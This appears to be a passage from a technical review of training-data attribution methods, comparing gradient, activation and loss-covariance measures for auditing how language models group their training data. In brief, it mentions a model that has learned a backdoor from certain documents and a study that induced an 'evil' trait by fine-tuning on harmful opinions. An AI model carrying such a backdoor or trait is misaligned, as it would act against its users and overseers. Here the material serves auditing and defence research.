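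2. Within a layer, the gradient from one token is the product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer and the error signal coming back to its outputs. Assume that these vary independently. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block would have 16 trillion entries. Two smaller matrices with 17 million entries in total can now stand in for it.
3. Use those matrices to find a set of directions for the layer's weights, then measure the curvature along each one separately. This correction is what distinguishes EK-FAC from an older method, K-FAC.
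4. To apply the inverse to a gradient, divide its component in each direction by that direction's curvature plus λ.

The first three steps are needed only once per model. But Kreer and colleagues point out that more data cannot remove the errors caused by the independence assumptions.

Even if the inverse takes little compute, searching all the pretraining data would require a gradient for every sequence, which takes about as much compute as pretraining. One of the paper's solutions was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. For the French recipe, such a filter could easily discard the English translation before its gradient was computed. The other solution was to compress the gradients of many queries and score them together, so that each training gradient had to be computed only once.

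Gradients also take up a lot of storage. At four bytes per number, one gradient from a billion-weight model takes up 4 gigabytes. Random projection replaces it with a much shorter list of numbers, each a random mixture of the original entries. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) keep 16,384 numbers per gradient, or about 66 kilobytes.

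This compression preserves dot products on average. In the toy model, we can mix the two entries of each gradient by adding or subtracting them. Adding gives 3 for the French recipe and 4 for the English one, and their product is 12. Subtracting gives 1 and 0, and their product is 0. The average of the two products is 6, the original dot product. Any single mixture can be far off, so researchers average over thousands of them.

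TRAK combines random projection with a correction for curvature. It shortens the gradients by random projection, then builds a matrix from the shortened training gradients to use in place of the Hessian. If each shortened gradient has 16,384 numbers, the matrix has about 268 million entries, few enough to invert directly. TRAK usually also averages its scores over several trained models, which reduces noise but makes the scores describe the training procedure more than the particular model under audit.

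### Clustering predictions into "quanta"

These scores can all rank training documents for a query, and they can also be the entries of a similarity kernel. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues used such a kernel to look for what they call quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or hasn't learned. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's weights should be similar.

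They used the smallest Pythia model in their study, with 19 million weights outside its embedding tables, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The method has four steps:

1. Pick 10,000 tokens that the model predicts with a probability above about 90%. Leave out those that it could get right by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text.
2. Compute the gradient for each token, without the embedding tables and normalisation layers, and scale it to a length of one.
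3. Convert the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 0 for opposite directions. The two recipes would score 0.90, and the French recipe and the notice 0.75.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for strongly linked groups. Michaud and colleagues asked for 400 clusters.

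Many clusters showed a coherent pattern. Most involved predicting a single token, usually for a consistent reason. A few were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, where the correct token varied. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained only the word "time" after "Once upon a", while another contained various nouns that had already appeared in the story.

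Single tokens dominate partly because of how the method works. The error signal that travels back through the network starts from the correct token, so leaving out the final embedding table does not remove the effect. Two predictions can therefore have similar gradients because they share the same correct token, even when the model reaches it in different ways.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on a small network trained on 500 known tasks. Each task was to say whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Gradients from the same task were more similar on average than gradients from different tasks, but cluster sizes did not match the tasks' true frequencies. The size of a gradient cluster is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the model uses a skill.

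*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) extended the approach to 100,000 tokens by using random projection and a simpler clustering algorithm. It also tried clustering by activations, and by activations and gradients combined. The researchers then traced which internal features produced the model's predictions in some clusters. In one cluster, where the word "to" came before a verb, the model used one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to", even though the cluster seemed to reflect a single skill. A second cluster, about continuing sequences, also combined several mechanisms. A coherent theme is therefore weak evidence that a cluster reflects a single mechanism.

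### Grouping whole documents

Michaud and colleagues put each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that each prediction relies on a single skill. They admit that this is probably unrealistic, and it would be even less realistic for documents. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) instead describes each document's gradient as a combination of a few shared directions, called atoms. The French recipe could then share one atom with its translation and another with the legal notice.

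Rosser fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs and computed gradients only for the 2.2 million weights that the fine-tuning changed. After correcting the gradients for curvature with EK-FAC, Rosser used an algorithm to look for 500 atoms. Each atom's coherence score was the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only five atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures.

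The most coherent atoms corresponded to types of task, such as correcting grammar, simple arithmetic and yes-or-no questions, rather than to subjects such as science or history. This might reflect the skills involved, but Kim and colleagues found that the format of an answer also strongly affects its gradient.

One advantage of atoms over clusters is that researchers can test an atom by moving the model's weights along its direction. Moving along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of responses with bullets from 33% to 94%, and moving the other way cut it to zero. That atom's coherence was only 0.103, so documents with loosely aligned gradients can still yield a direction that controls the model's behaviour.

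Gradient clusters can also reveal where data came from. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clustered the gradients of training examples written by different teacher models. The clusters matched the true teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%, a measure that combines precision and recall. This could help an auditor separate sources in a mixed dataset, although the teachers' styles may have been distinct enough for a simple text classifier to do the same.

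### What can distort gradient scores

Besides long passages, examples the model gets wrong can have large gradients that inflate their dot products. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples appeared as strong influences on many test examples, so they filtered out these training examples to find clearer patterns.

Sometimes, though, the size of the gradient is useful. An example's self-influence is the dot product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. Examples with wrong labels tend to have long gradients. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of a set of photographs wrong labels, then ranked all the images by self-influence, using only the last layer's gradients. Over 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth.

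Taking the cosine between gradients removes differences in their size but not in their noise. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that scores in LESS still track the length of the answer, even though it uses cosines. Noise also lowers the cosine between two datasets, so Kim and colleagues divide it by a measure of how well the gradients within each dataset agree. If the average cosine is 0.04 within each dataset and 0.02 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.5, whereas the 0.02 alone might suggest that the datasets are unrelated.

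Gradients also shrink when the model already predicts a document well. The error signal for the correct token is one minus the token's probability, so it falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%. A text the model has memorised can therefore have a tiny gradient and a low dot product with every other document, including its own near-copies. Gradients from checkpoints saved before the model learned the text may still show which documents are related to it.

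Another problem is that gradients change when a network's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves its outputs the same. If we double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, the gradients for the incoming weights halve and those for the outgoing weights double. Suppose the two toy weights belong to a larger network, with the first leading into one such unit and the second leading out of another. Rescaling both units changes the gradients to (1, 2) for the French recipe, (1, 4) for the English one and (3, −4) for the notice. The French recipe's dot product with the notice changes from 10 to −5, although the model makes the same predictions.

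The dot product still correctly describes the next training step, because training would proceed differently from the rescaled weights, but it is a less reliable description of what the model has learned. An exact inverse Hessian would cancel the effect of rescaling, but damping brings some of it back by treating all weights as if they had the same scale. The Gaussian term in SGLD has the same flaw.

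The scores also depend on which layers are included. The input embedding table has one row per token, and a document's gradient is zero in the rows for tokens it doesn't contain. Including this table would give the French recipe and the notice some overlap just because both contain "les". Kim and colleagues leave out the embedding tables for this reason. The 2023 study of large models used only the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. It found that matches from the lowest and highest layers were closer to the wording, while those from the middle layers were more abstract.

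Using only the last layer takes little compute, but it changes what the score measures. For a single prediction, the last layer's gradient is the product of the activations entering it and the model's error. The dot product of two of these gradients is the similarity of the activations multiplied by the similarity of the errors, so two predictions with nearly identical activations can still score zero if their errors are orthogonal.

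## How do activations group documents?

Unlike a gradient, an activation doesn't depend on the model's error, so an activation measure needs no backward pass.

### Turning a document into one vector

Comparing documents by their activations takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Reduce that layer's activations to one vector per document, using the last token or an average.
3. Normalise the result, for example by subtracting the average vector of the whole collection.
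4. Compute the cosine for each pair of documents.

The final layer is often not the best choice for the first step. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested every layer of three models on a benchmark of text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. However, the layer that scores best on these tasks may not be the one that best reveals how the model groups its data.

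The last token has an advantage in the second step because its activation depends on the whole document, while in models like Llama each earlier token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. But the model also uses the last token's activation to predict what follows, so a recipe and a legal notice could have similar activations just because a new paragraph comes next in both.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared averaged activations with last-token activations for finding the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. On one test set, a basic score found the right step 39% of the time with averaged activations and 29% with the last token. On another set, both found it 21% of the time. A third option is to take the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor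 the Same Directions*, found that the last token worked better for detecting truthfulness and sentiment.

### When every document looks alike

Activations often share a large component that has little to do with any particular document. Suppose each document's activations have only two entries, and the average over a large collection is (10, 1). The French recipe is at (11, 2), its English translation at (12, 6) and the French legal notice at (11, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 1), (2, 5) and (1, −1).

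| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| French recipe and English recipe | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| French recipe and legal notice | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| English recipe and legal notice | 0.89 | −0.39 |

Before the subtraction, all three documents look alike and the French recipe is closest to the notice. Afterwards it is closest to its translation.

The result depends on the collection used to compute the average. If most of the documents were recipes and the average were (11.5, 4), the two recipes would lie on opposite sides of it, with a cosine of −1. The French recipe and the notice would have a cosine of 0.99. Adding many recipes to the collection can therefore change the neighbours of documents already there.

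The size of the shared component varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be unusually high in the Llama and Mistral models but below average in the Pythia model.

The cosine similarity between unrelated words also varies between layers of the same model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations of each word type in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The typical distance of these averages from their common centre was about 0.8 times the centre's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If the departures from the centre were at right angles to it and to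 each other, the averages for two unrelated words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.61 in the earlier layers and 0.92 in the last.

The pooling method also affects how similar texts appear. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Ten sentences on subjects such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 when compared by their final summaries, and 0.453 when compared by their averaged token outputs.

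Subtracting the average is not always enough, because a few entries may also vary far more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel studied several older models whose activations have 768 entries in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single entry contributed over 99% of the average cosine. When they removed one entry from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the old ones, so the neighbours were almost entirely different.

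Their remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation. It brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. But rescaling can amplify unimportant directions, which may be why it pushed reworded sentences apart in Godoy Ortiz's experiment.

### RepSim, averages and attention patterns

RepSim (representation similarity) usually compares last-token activations from the final layer. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested it on fine-tuning data with known classes. One dataset had sentences expressing five emotions, another had ten ways of transforming a sentence (such as reversing the word order), and a third had ten types of arithmetic problem. For each test example, they checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class.

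With Llama 2 7B, RepSim was right 88.5% of the time on emotions and 100% on the other two datasets. The best of three gradient methods scored 33.2%, 39.0% and 99.0%. RepSim was less accurate when it retrieved longer lists. On emotions, a list as long as the relevant class contained only 48% of that class.

A measure can score well on this test by identifying the type of task, whether or not the examples it selects influenced the model. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. The models trained on RepSim's selections did better on emotions and transformations, which is some evidence that the neighbours it finds are useful for training as well as similar.

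Schoenegger and Roth compare RepSim with two other measures that use the model's internal states. One averages the final layer's activations over all tokens. The other summarises attention instead of the content of the activations. For each layer, they build a table of how much each token contributes to every other token and keep its 128 largest singular values, which measure the strength of the table's main patterns.

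Reordering the rows or columns of such a table does not change its singular values. The summary therefore records how information flows but not which words it flows between, so two texts with no subject in common could match if they have the same structure. The summary also depends on length, because a 50-token document has at most 50 non-zero singular values per layer.

### Sparse autoencoders and overlapping groups

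The cosine reduces everything two documents have in common to one number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the reasons by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It is a small network with two parts:

- The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, a = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ typically sets negative values to zero.
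- The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths, x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

In a standard version that *Position* (2025) describes, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖x − x̂‖² + c × Σ|aᵢ|

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty. The language model stays fixed. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and every feature's direction has a length of one. Two features along the axes can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, which total 7, while a single feature along (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of only 5. If activations often point that way, the penalty favors learning that direction as one feature, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept.

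Each feature defines a group, namely the documents in which it is active. Suppose an SAE has these four features:

| | French | Cooking | Instructions | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| English recipe | no | yes | yes | no |
| Legal notice | yes | no | no | yes |

As with Rosser's gradient atoms, the French recipe can share one group with its translation and another with the notice, whereas ordinary clustering would put it in only one group. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two documents share divided by the number that either has, is 2/3 for the two recipes and 1/4 for the French recipe and the notice. If the auditor keeps only the language feature, the first similarity falls to 0 and the second rises to 1.

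In practice, a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, a problem known as feature absorption. For example, a "cooking" feature might not activate on a lentil recipe because a "lentils" feature does, and the recipe would then be missing from the cooking group for no apparent reason.

### Groups found in real text

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, directly clustered activations from BERT, an older Google language model. They took about 210,000 words in context from news articles, leaving out function words and frequent words, and repeatedly merged the closest groups until 1,000 remained. They chose 1,000 clusters to avoid very large and very small ones, so the number does not show that BERT has 1,000 concepts.

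Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 of them, or 87%, to be meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers in percentages, and another contained decimal numbers in sums of money. The clusters received 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning. Only 30% of all 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, even though a match required only 90% of a cluster's words to share it. Lower layers grouped words more by form, and higher layers grouped them more by meaning. Like the susceptibility clusters in Pythia, these are groups of words, not documents.

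In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with whole documents, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. For each document, they kept each feature's highest value across all tokens. A language model labelled the features by comparing phrases that activated them with phrases that did not.

Clustering 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by ordinary text embeddings produced groups about money, time or counting objects. Clustering them using only the 500 features whose labels best matched "step by step reasoning" produced groups based on how the solutions were written, such as with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These groups were less clear-cut. A language model using only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of solutions to the right group, compared with over 90% for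 two of the three subject groups.

They also audited 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for unexpected co-occurrences between features in the prompts and features in the responses, and found that mathematical features in the prompts occurred with "hope" in the responses. Many answers to maths prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use this phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character, and sometimes for coding questions. Running Tulu-3 on new prompts was necessary to show that it had learned the pattern, because the SAE analysis only showed that the pattern was in the data.

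In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) combined SAE groups with influence functions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data containing harmful opinions, grouped the examples by their active features, and calculated how much each group contributed to an "evil" trait. Removing the most influential groups and retraining reduced the trait. The reduction was larger when they measured influence on an internal direction representing the trait than on a single test response.

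### Embeddings from another model

Neither of those studies grouped the data by the audited model's own activations. Jiang and colleagues processed Tulu-3's data with Llama 3.3 70B, and Kowal and colleagues used an SAE for a Gemma model to group data for Qwen. Text-embedding models, which companies train for search and clustering, are also external to the audited model, and Schoenegger and Roth classify them separately from the model's internal states.

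An external model gives the same similarities between documents whichever model is being audited. If one copy of Llama has learned a backdoor from a set of documents and another has not, the external embeddings of those documents are identical in both audits. The embeddings can reveal a suspicious pattern in the text, but not whether the audited model responds to it. Some researchers train external embeddings to predict the results of retraining, so those embeddings contain indirect information about a model's behaviour.

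External embeddings also have a large shared component. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, subtracted the average embedding, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each entry. The median cosine similarity between two papers then fell from 0.833 to −0.010.

Activations can also group texts by language. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded German and French summaries of Swiss court cases with a multilingual model. The two languages separated almost perfectly along the direction in which the vectors varied most. After the researchers removed all the information about language that a linear classifier could use, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first in one multilingual search test rose from 18% to 83%.

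The model may group the recipes and the notice by language. Removing language information from its activations is useful for a search engine, but it would hide this from an auditor who wants to know how the model groups them.

### What activations leave out

Activations usually don't depend on the target, the token the model was supposed to predict. For example, the training documents "12 × 12 = 144" and "12 × 12 = 146" are the same up to the equals sign, so their activations there are identical and have a cosine of 1. But if each answer is a single token and the model gives both a probability of 50%, the gradients for the two answers point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

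Averaging over the whole document includes the answer as one more token the model has processed, but doesn't directly measure how badly the model predicted it. This may help explain a failure that Kowal and colleagues report. Their simplest method scored each training example by how far its activations pointed in the "evil" direction. It worked well on harmful opinions and bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on maths solutions with mistakes, even though training on those could also bring out the trait.

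A feature can also be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. Suppose one entry of the activation vector holds a concept plus some noise, and a second holds only the noise. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second entry from the first, but changing the second entry would not change the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker looked for this gap in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for steering the model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its output. They kept the side effects on unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the results fitted their prediction that steering would work better with directions closer to the difference between the two classes' average activations.

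SAE features have the same weakness. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites earlier work in which the features that detected a concept in the input hardly overlapped with those that controlled it in the output. Timkey and van Schijndel set each entry of the activation vector to zero in turn and found that the entries that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. High activation similarity is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two documents in the same way, unless someone also changes the shared feature and checks the output.

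### The cost of one forward pass

Activation-based measures have these weaknesses, but they take far less computation than influence functions. In a test by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 training examples, scoring activations against a direction took 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. A variant that subtracts the activations of the model's own answer from those of the training answer took 142 seconds. It recovers some information about the target and worked in some cases where the simplest method failed.

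Activations also take up little space. An activation vector from Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing one vector for each of the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 3 terabytes, while compressed gradients with 16,384 numbers each would take about 24 terabytes. An auditor could therefore compute activations for a whole collection and use gradients or weight perturbations only on a shortlist, but the shortlist might leave out a document like "12 × 12 = 146".

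## How are the three kinds of measure related mathematically?

Loss covariance and gradient similarity are closely related. If the weight perturbations are small and roughly Gaussian, the covariance of two documents' losses is a dot product of their gradients, corrected for curvature. The gradient for each layer's weights is in turn the product of the activations entering that layer and an error signal. The link between activations and loss covariance is much weaker and holds only in special cases.

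### From perturbations to gradients

Write w for the deviation from the trained weights, so that the trained model is at w = 0. If training has reached a minimum, the total loss has no slope there, and nearby it is roughly L(0) + ½w·Hw, where H is the Hessian. The sampling distribution then becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ w·(βH + γI)w)

where I is the identity matrix. This is a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹. Kreer and colleagues derive the loss covariance from it in three steps:

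1. Replace each document's loss with its linear part, ℓ(0) + g·w, where g is the document's gradient at the trained weights.
2. The constants ℓ(0) don't affect the covariance, which leaves Cov(g·w, g′·w).
3. Since w has covariance matrix Σ, this equals g·Σg′.

The BIF is −g·Σg′. When β is 1, this is exactly the influence function with damping γ, so the localisation strength in SGLD acts as damping. For other values of β, the damping is γ/β.

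For Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20 and γ to 4,000, which amounts to a damping of 200 on the Hessian of the average loss. In this approximation, all directions with curvature far below 200 get nearly the same weight, as they would in a plain dot product of gradients.

The correction for curvature can make a large difference. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and the loss has a curvature of 9 along the first weight and 0 along the second. The sampled weights then have variances of 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1, so Σ = diag(0.1, 1). Take two documents with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1):

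- The plain dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each gradient has a squared length of 10, so the cosine is 0.80.
- The loss covariance is 0.1 × 9 − 1 × 1 = −0.1 and each loss has a variance of 0.1 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 1.9, so the correlation is about −0.05.

The gradients agree along the first weight, but the sampler hardly moves that weight because doing so would raise the training loss. It moves more freely along the second weight, where the gradients disagree. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) explains that flat directions count much more than steep ones in Σ.

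The size of the effect depends on γ. Here are the same two documents with three settings:

| γ | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 100 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0092 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The loss correlation is almost the plain cosine when localisation is strong, but depends almost entirely on the flat direction when localisation is weak. This may partly explain why changing γ gave the images in Inception-v1 different neighbours.

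The formula also relaxes the assumption, in the result about disjoint weights, that two tasks share no weights. Suppose the steepest direction of the loss is (1, 1) and the flattest is (1, −1). Two documents with gradients along these directions both depend on both weights, yet g·Σg′ is zero. To first order, the documents only need to use separate directions of the Hessian for g·Σg′ to be zero.

Multiplying each gradient by the square root of Σ applies half of the correction to each, so the corrected score becomes an ordinary dot product. Schoenegger and Roth instead represent a document by its gradient times the full inverse Hessian. They score training examples with the standard influence formula, but when they compare the representations themselves, the dot product applies the correction twice. In the example with γ = 1, using the full Σ on both sides would give a cosine of −0.83 instead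 of −0.05.

### Where the link breaks

The linear approximation ignores the curvature of each document's loss. Kreer and colleagues show that this curvature adds ½tr(H_AΣH_BΣ) to the covariance, where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two documents' losses and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Products of one loss's linear part and the other's quadratic part contribute nothing because the Gaussian is symmetric, which is why the losses 2 + w and 2 + w² had zero covariance.

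The extra term matters most when both gradients are zero. The gradient cosine is then zero divided by zero, so it is undefined, but the losses can still move together. Suppose they are ½(u·w)² and ½(v·w)² for two fixed vectors u and v:

1. Both u·w and v·w are Gaussian with a mean of zero, and their covariance is u·Σv.
2. For any two such variables, the covariance of their squares is twice the square of their covariance, or 2(u·Σv)².
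3. The two factors of ½ multiply this by ¼, so the loss covariance is ½(u·Σv)².

If Σ is the identity matrix and u and v are unit vectors at 45 degrees, then u·v is 0.707 and the covariance is 0.25. Each loss has a variance of 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5. The correlation can't be negative in this case, because both losses are at their minimum, so no perturbation can lower either one.

When the model predicts a text almost perfectly, the loss on that text has both a tiny gradient and a tiny curvature. For example, with two possible next tokens and a probability of 99% for the right one, the loss has a slope of about 0.01 in magnitude and a curvature of 0.0099 with respect to the model's score for that token. The curvature term therefore doesn't automatically dominate as the model becomes more confident.

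Larger perturbations can reverse the sign of a correlation. For example, the losses w + ½w² and −w + ½w² have opposite gradients and the same curvature. Their correlation is −0.99 when w has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.33 when the standard deviation is 2, because the shared rise in loss then outweighs the difference in slope. This shared rise makes documents look more alike than they are when perturbations are large.

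The Gaussian can also describe the sampled weights poorly. For example, a total loss of w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, so with β = 1 and γ = 0.01 the approximation gives w a standard deviation of 10. The true standard deviation is about 0.58, because w⁴ rises steeply away from zero. Kreer and colleagues call the approximation invalid for neural networks, which have many directions without curvature. They use it to show how the BIF extends influence functions, but compute the BIF by sampling.

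In a model without such directions, more data would improve the approximation. The total loss curves more sharply as the number of examples n grows, so the linear term shrinks as 1/n and the next terms as 1/n².

### What singular learning theory adds

Roughly, a model is regular if every small change in its weights changes its predictions, and singular otherwise. Statisticians have studied loss covariances in regular models for some time. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) uses the covariance of log-likelihoods over a Bayesian posterior, which is closely related to the loss kernel. With enough data, a dot product of gradients corrected for curvature approximates this covariance too.

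Iba also gives a formula for interactions between pairs of training examples. It averages the product of three deviations from the mean, one for the quantity of interest and one for each example, whereas a covariance averages the product of two. This measures how the effect of one example changes when the other gets more weight. The samples used to compute the loss kernel could therefore also help detect near-duplicates, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate scores.

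Neural networks are singular, so the Gaussian results don't apply to them, but singular learning theory offers two results that don't need a Gaussian. One uses the diagonal of the loss kernel, which holds the variance of each document's loss. The sum of these variances over the training set estimates the singular fluctuation, which helps determine how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data.

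The other result justifies the sampling distribution. An auditor might want to average over all weights whose loss is within some cutoff of the minimum, but that region is hard to sample from. Adam and colleagues prove that the averages weighted by exp(−βL) for all β contain the same information as integrals over the low-loss regions for all cutoffs. In practice, researchers use only one or a few values of β and add a localisation term that the proof leaves out.

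Neither result covers the off-diagonal entries, which are the similarity scores between different documents. The loss kernel also has no population version, meaning an exact quantity, defined for unlimited data, that the computed kernel estimates. Singular learning theory provides one for the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter. Researchers estimate that coefficient from the same kind of SGLD samples.

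Adam and colleagues conjecture that a similar quantity exists for the loss kernel, but they neither define it nor prove that the kernel converges to it. They hope it would stay the same under reparameterizations of the weights that don't change the model's predictions. Iba discusses a population version of the related kernel, though mostly for regular models. For now, a loss correlation of 0.6 between two documents can be interpreted only relative to the β, γ and parameterization used to compute it.

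### From gradients to activations

The final layer of a language model multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix W, which gives a score for every possible next token. The model then converts the scores to probabilities. Its error vector e is the list of these probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The gradient for W is built from e and h:

1. The entry of W in row i and column j multiplies h_j and adds the result to the score of token i. The derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is therefore e_i × h_j.
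2. The dot product of two such gradients is the sum of e_i × h_j × e′_i × h′_j over all rows and columns.
3. This sum splits into two factors, (e·e′) × (h·h′).

The length of a gradient is likewise the length of the error times the length of the activation, so the gradient cosine is the cosine of the errors times the cosine of the activations. For the training documents "12 × 12 = 144" and "12 × 12 = 146", the activations before the answer are identical. If the model assigns each answer a probability of 50%, the errors on the two answer tokens are (−0.5, 0.5) for the first document and (0.5, −0.5) for the second. The gradient cosine is therefore −1 × 1 = −1.

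The error factor is also larger when documents share a next token, as they do in most of Michaud and colleagues' clusters. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 20% in each of two contexts, so the error for that token is −0.8 each time. If the correct token is the same in both contexts, it adds 0.64 to e·e′. If the correct tokens differ and each has a probability of 1% in the other context, the two together add −0.016.

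For whole documents, the dot product of the two gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each document, of their activation similarity times their error similarity. The dot product of the two averaged activation vectors is the same sum without the error similarities, divided by the number of token pairs. Averaging activations therefore weights easy and hard tokens equally, whereas tokens that the model already predicts well contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

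### When all the layers count

The same factorisation holds for each linear layer inside the network, with the activations entering the layer in place of h and the error signal backpropagated to its outputs in place of e. The full gradient dot product is the sum of the layers' contributions. Suppose the activation dot products of two predictions are 10 in one layer and 4 in another, and the corresponding error dot products are 0.2 and −0.5. The layers contribute 2 and −2, so the gradients are orthogonal even though the activations are similar in both layers.

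To separate the errors from the rest of the model, researchers use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which compares the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its losses. For a network with a single output f, it is

NTK(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the output's gradient. If the NTK of two inputs is 8 and their loss derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5, the dot product of their loss gradients is 0.5 × −0.5 × 8 = −2. The NTK doesn't depend on the correct answers, so an auditor can compute it for unlabelled data. It differs from activation similarity because it covers every layer's weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the NTK as a model-specific measure of similarity between inputs.

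A language model has one output per possible token, so the NTK of two predictions is a matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduce such a matrix to one number by adding up its diagonal, which compares each output only with itself. They then divide by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine.

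*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) restates the best-known result about the NTK, which is that as the layers of a randomly initialised network get wider, its NTK approaches a fixed kernel. Training a very wide network is then almost the same as training a linear model whose inputs are the network's initial gradients. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that, for a class of convex losses and with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, the gap between the network and the linear model shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the width.

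But a fixed kernel can't explain how a model learns to group its data. In the infinite-width limit, the similarity of two recipes depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random starting weights, whatever the training text contains. Engel and colleagues note that infinitely wide networks do not reproduce the feature learning of real ones. An auditor would therefore compute the NTK at the trained weights, where it describes how the model would respond to a small further change.

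### Results that cover several methods

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023), show that many attribution methods have the same form. They start from requirements that a score should meet. For example, a training example that has no effect on the model's prediction for itself should have no effect on any other prediction. If two examples each affect their own predictions, and the first has no effect on the second, then the second should have no effect on the first. For any loop of examples, the product of the scores around the loop should be the same in either direction.

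Together with two technical conditions, these requirements hold only for scores of the form

score = α × K(training example, query)

Here α is the importance of the training example, which is the same for every query, and K is a similarity kernel. Several familiar methods differ mainly in their choice of K:

| Method | Similarity kernel |
|---|---|
| Representer points | dot product of last-layer activations |
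| TracIn | NTK, with a separate kernel for each checkpoint |
| Influence functions | NTK with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients |

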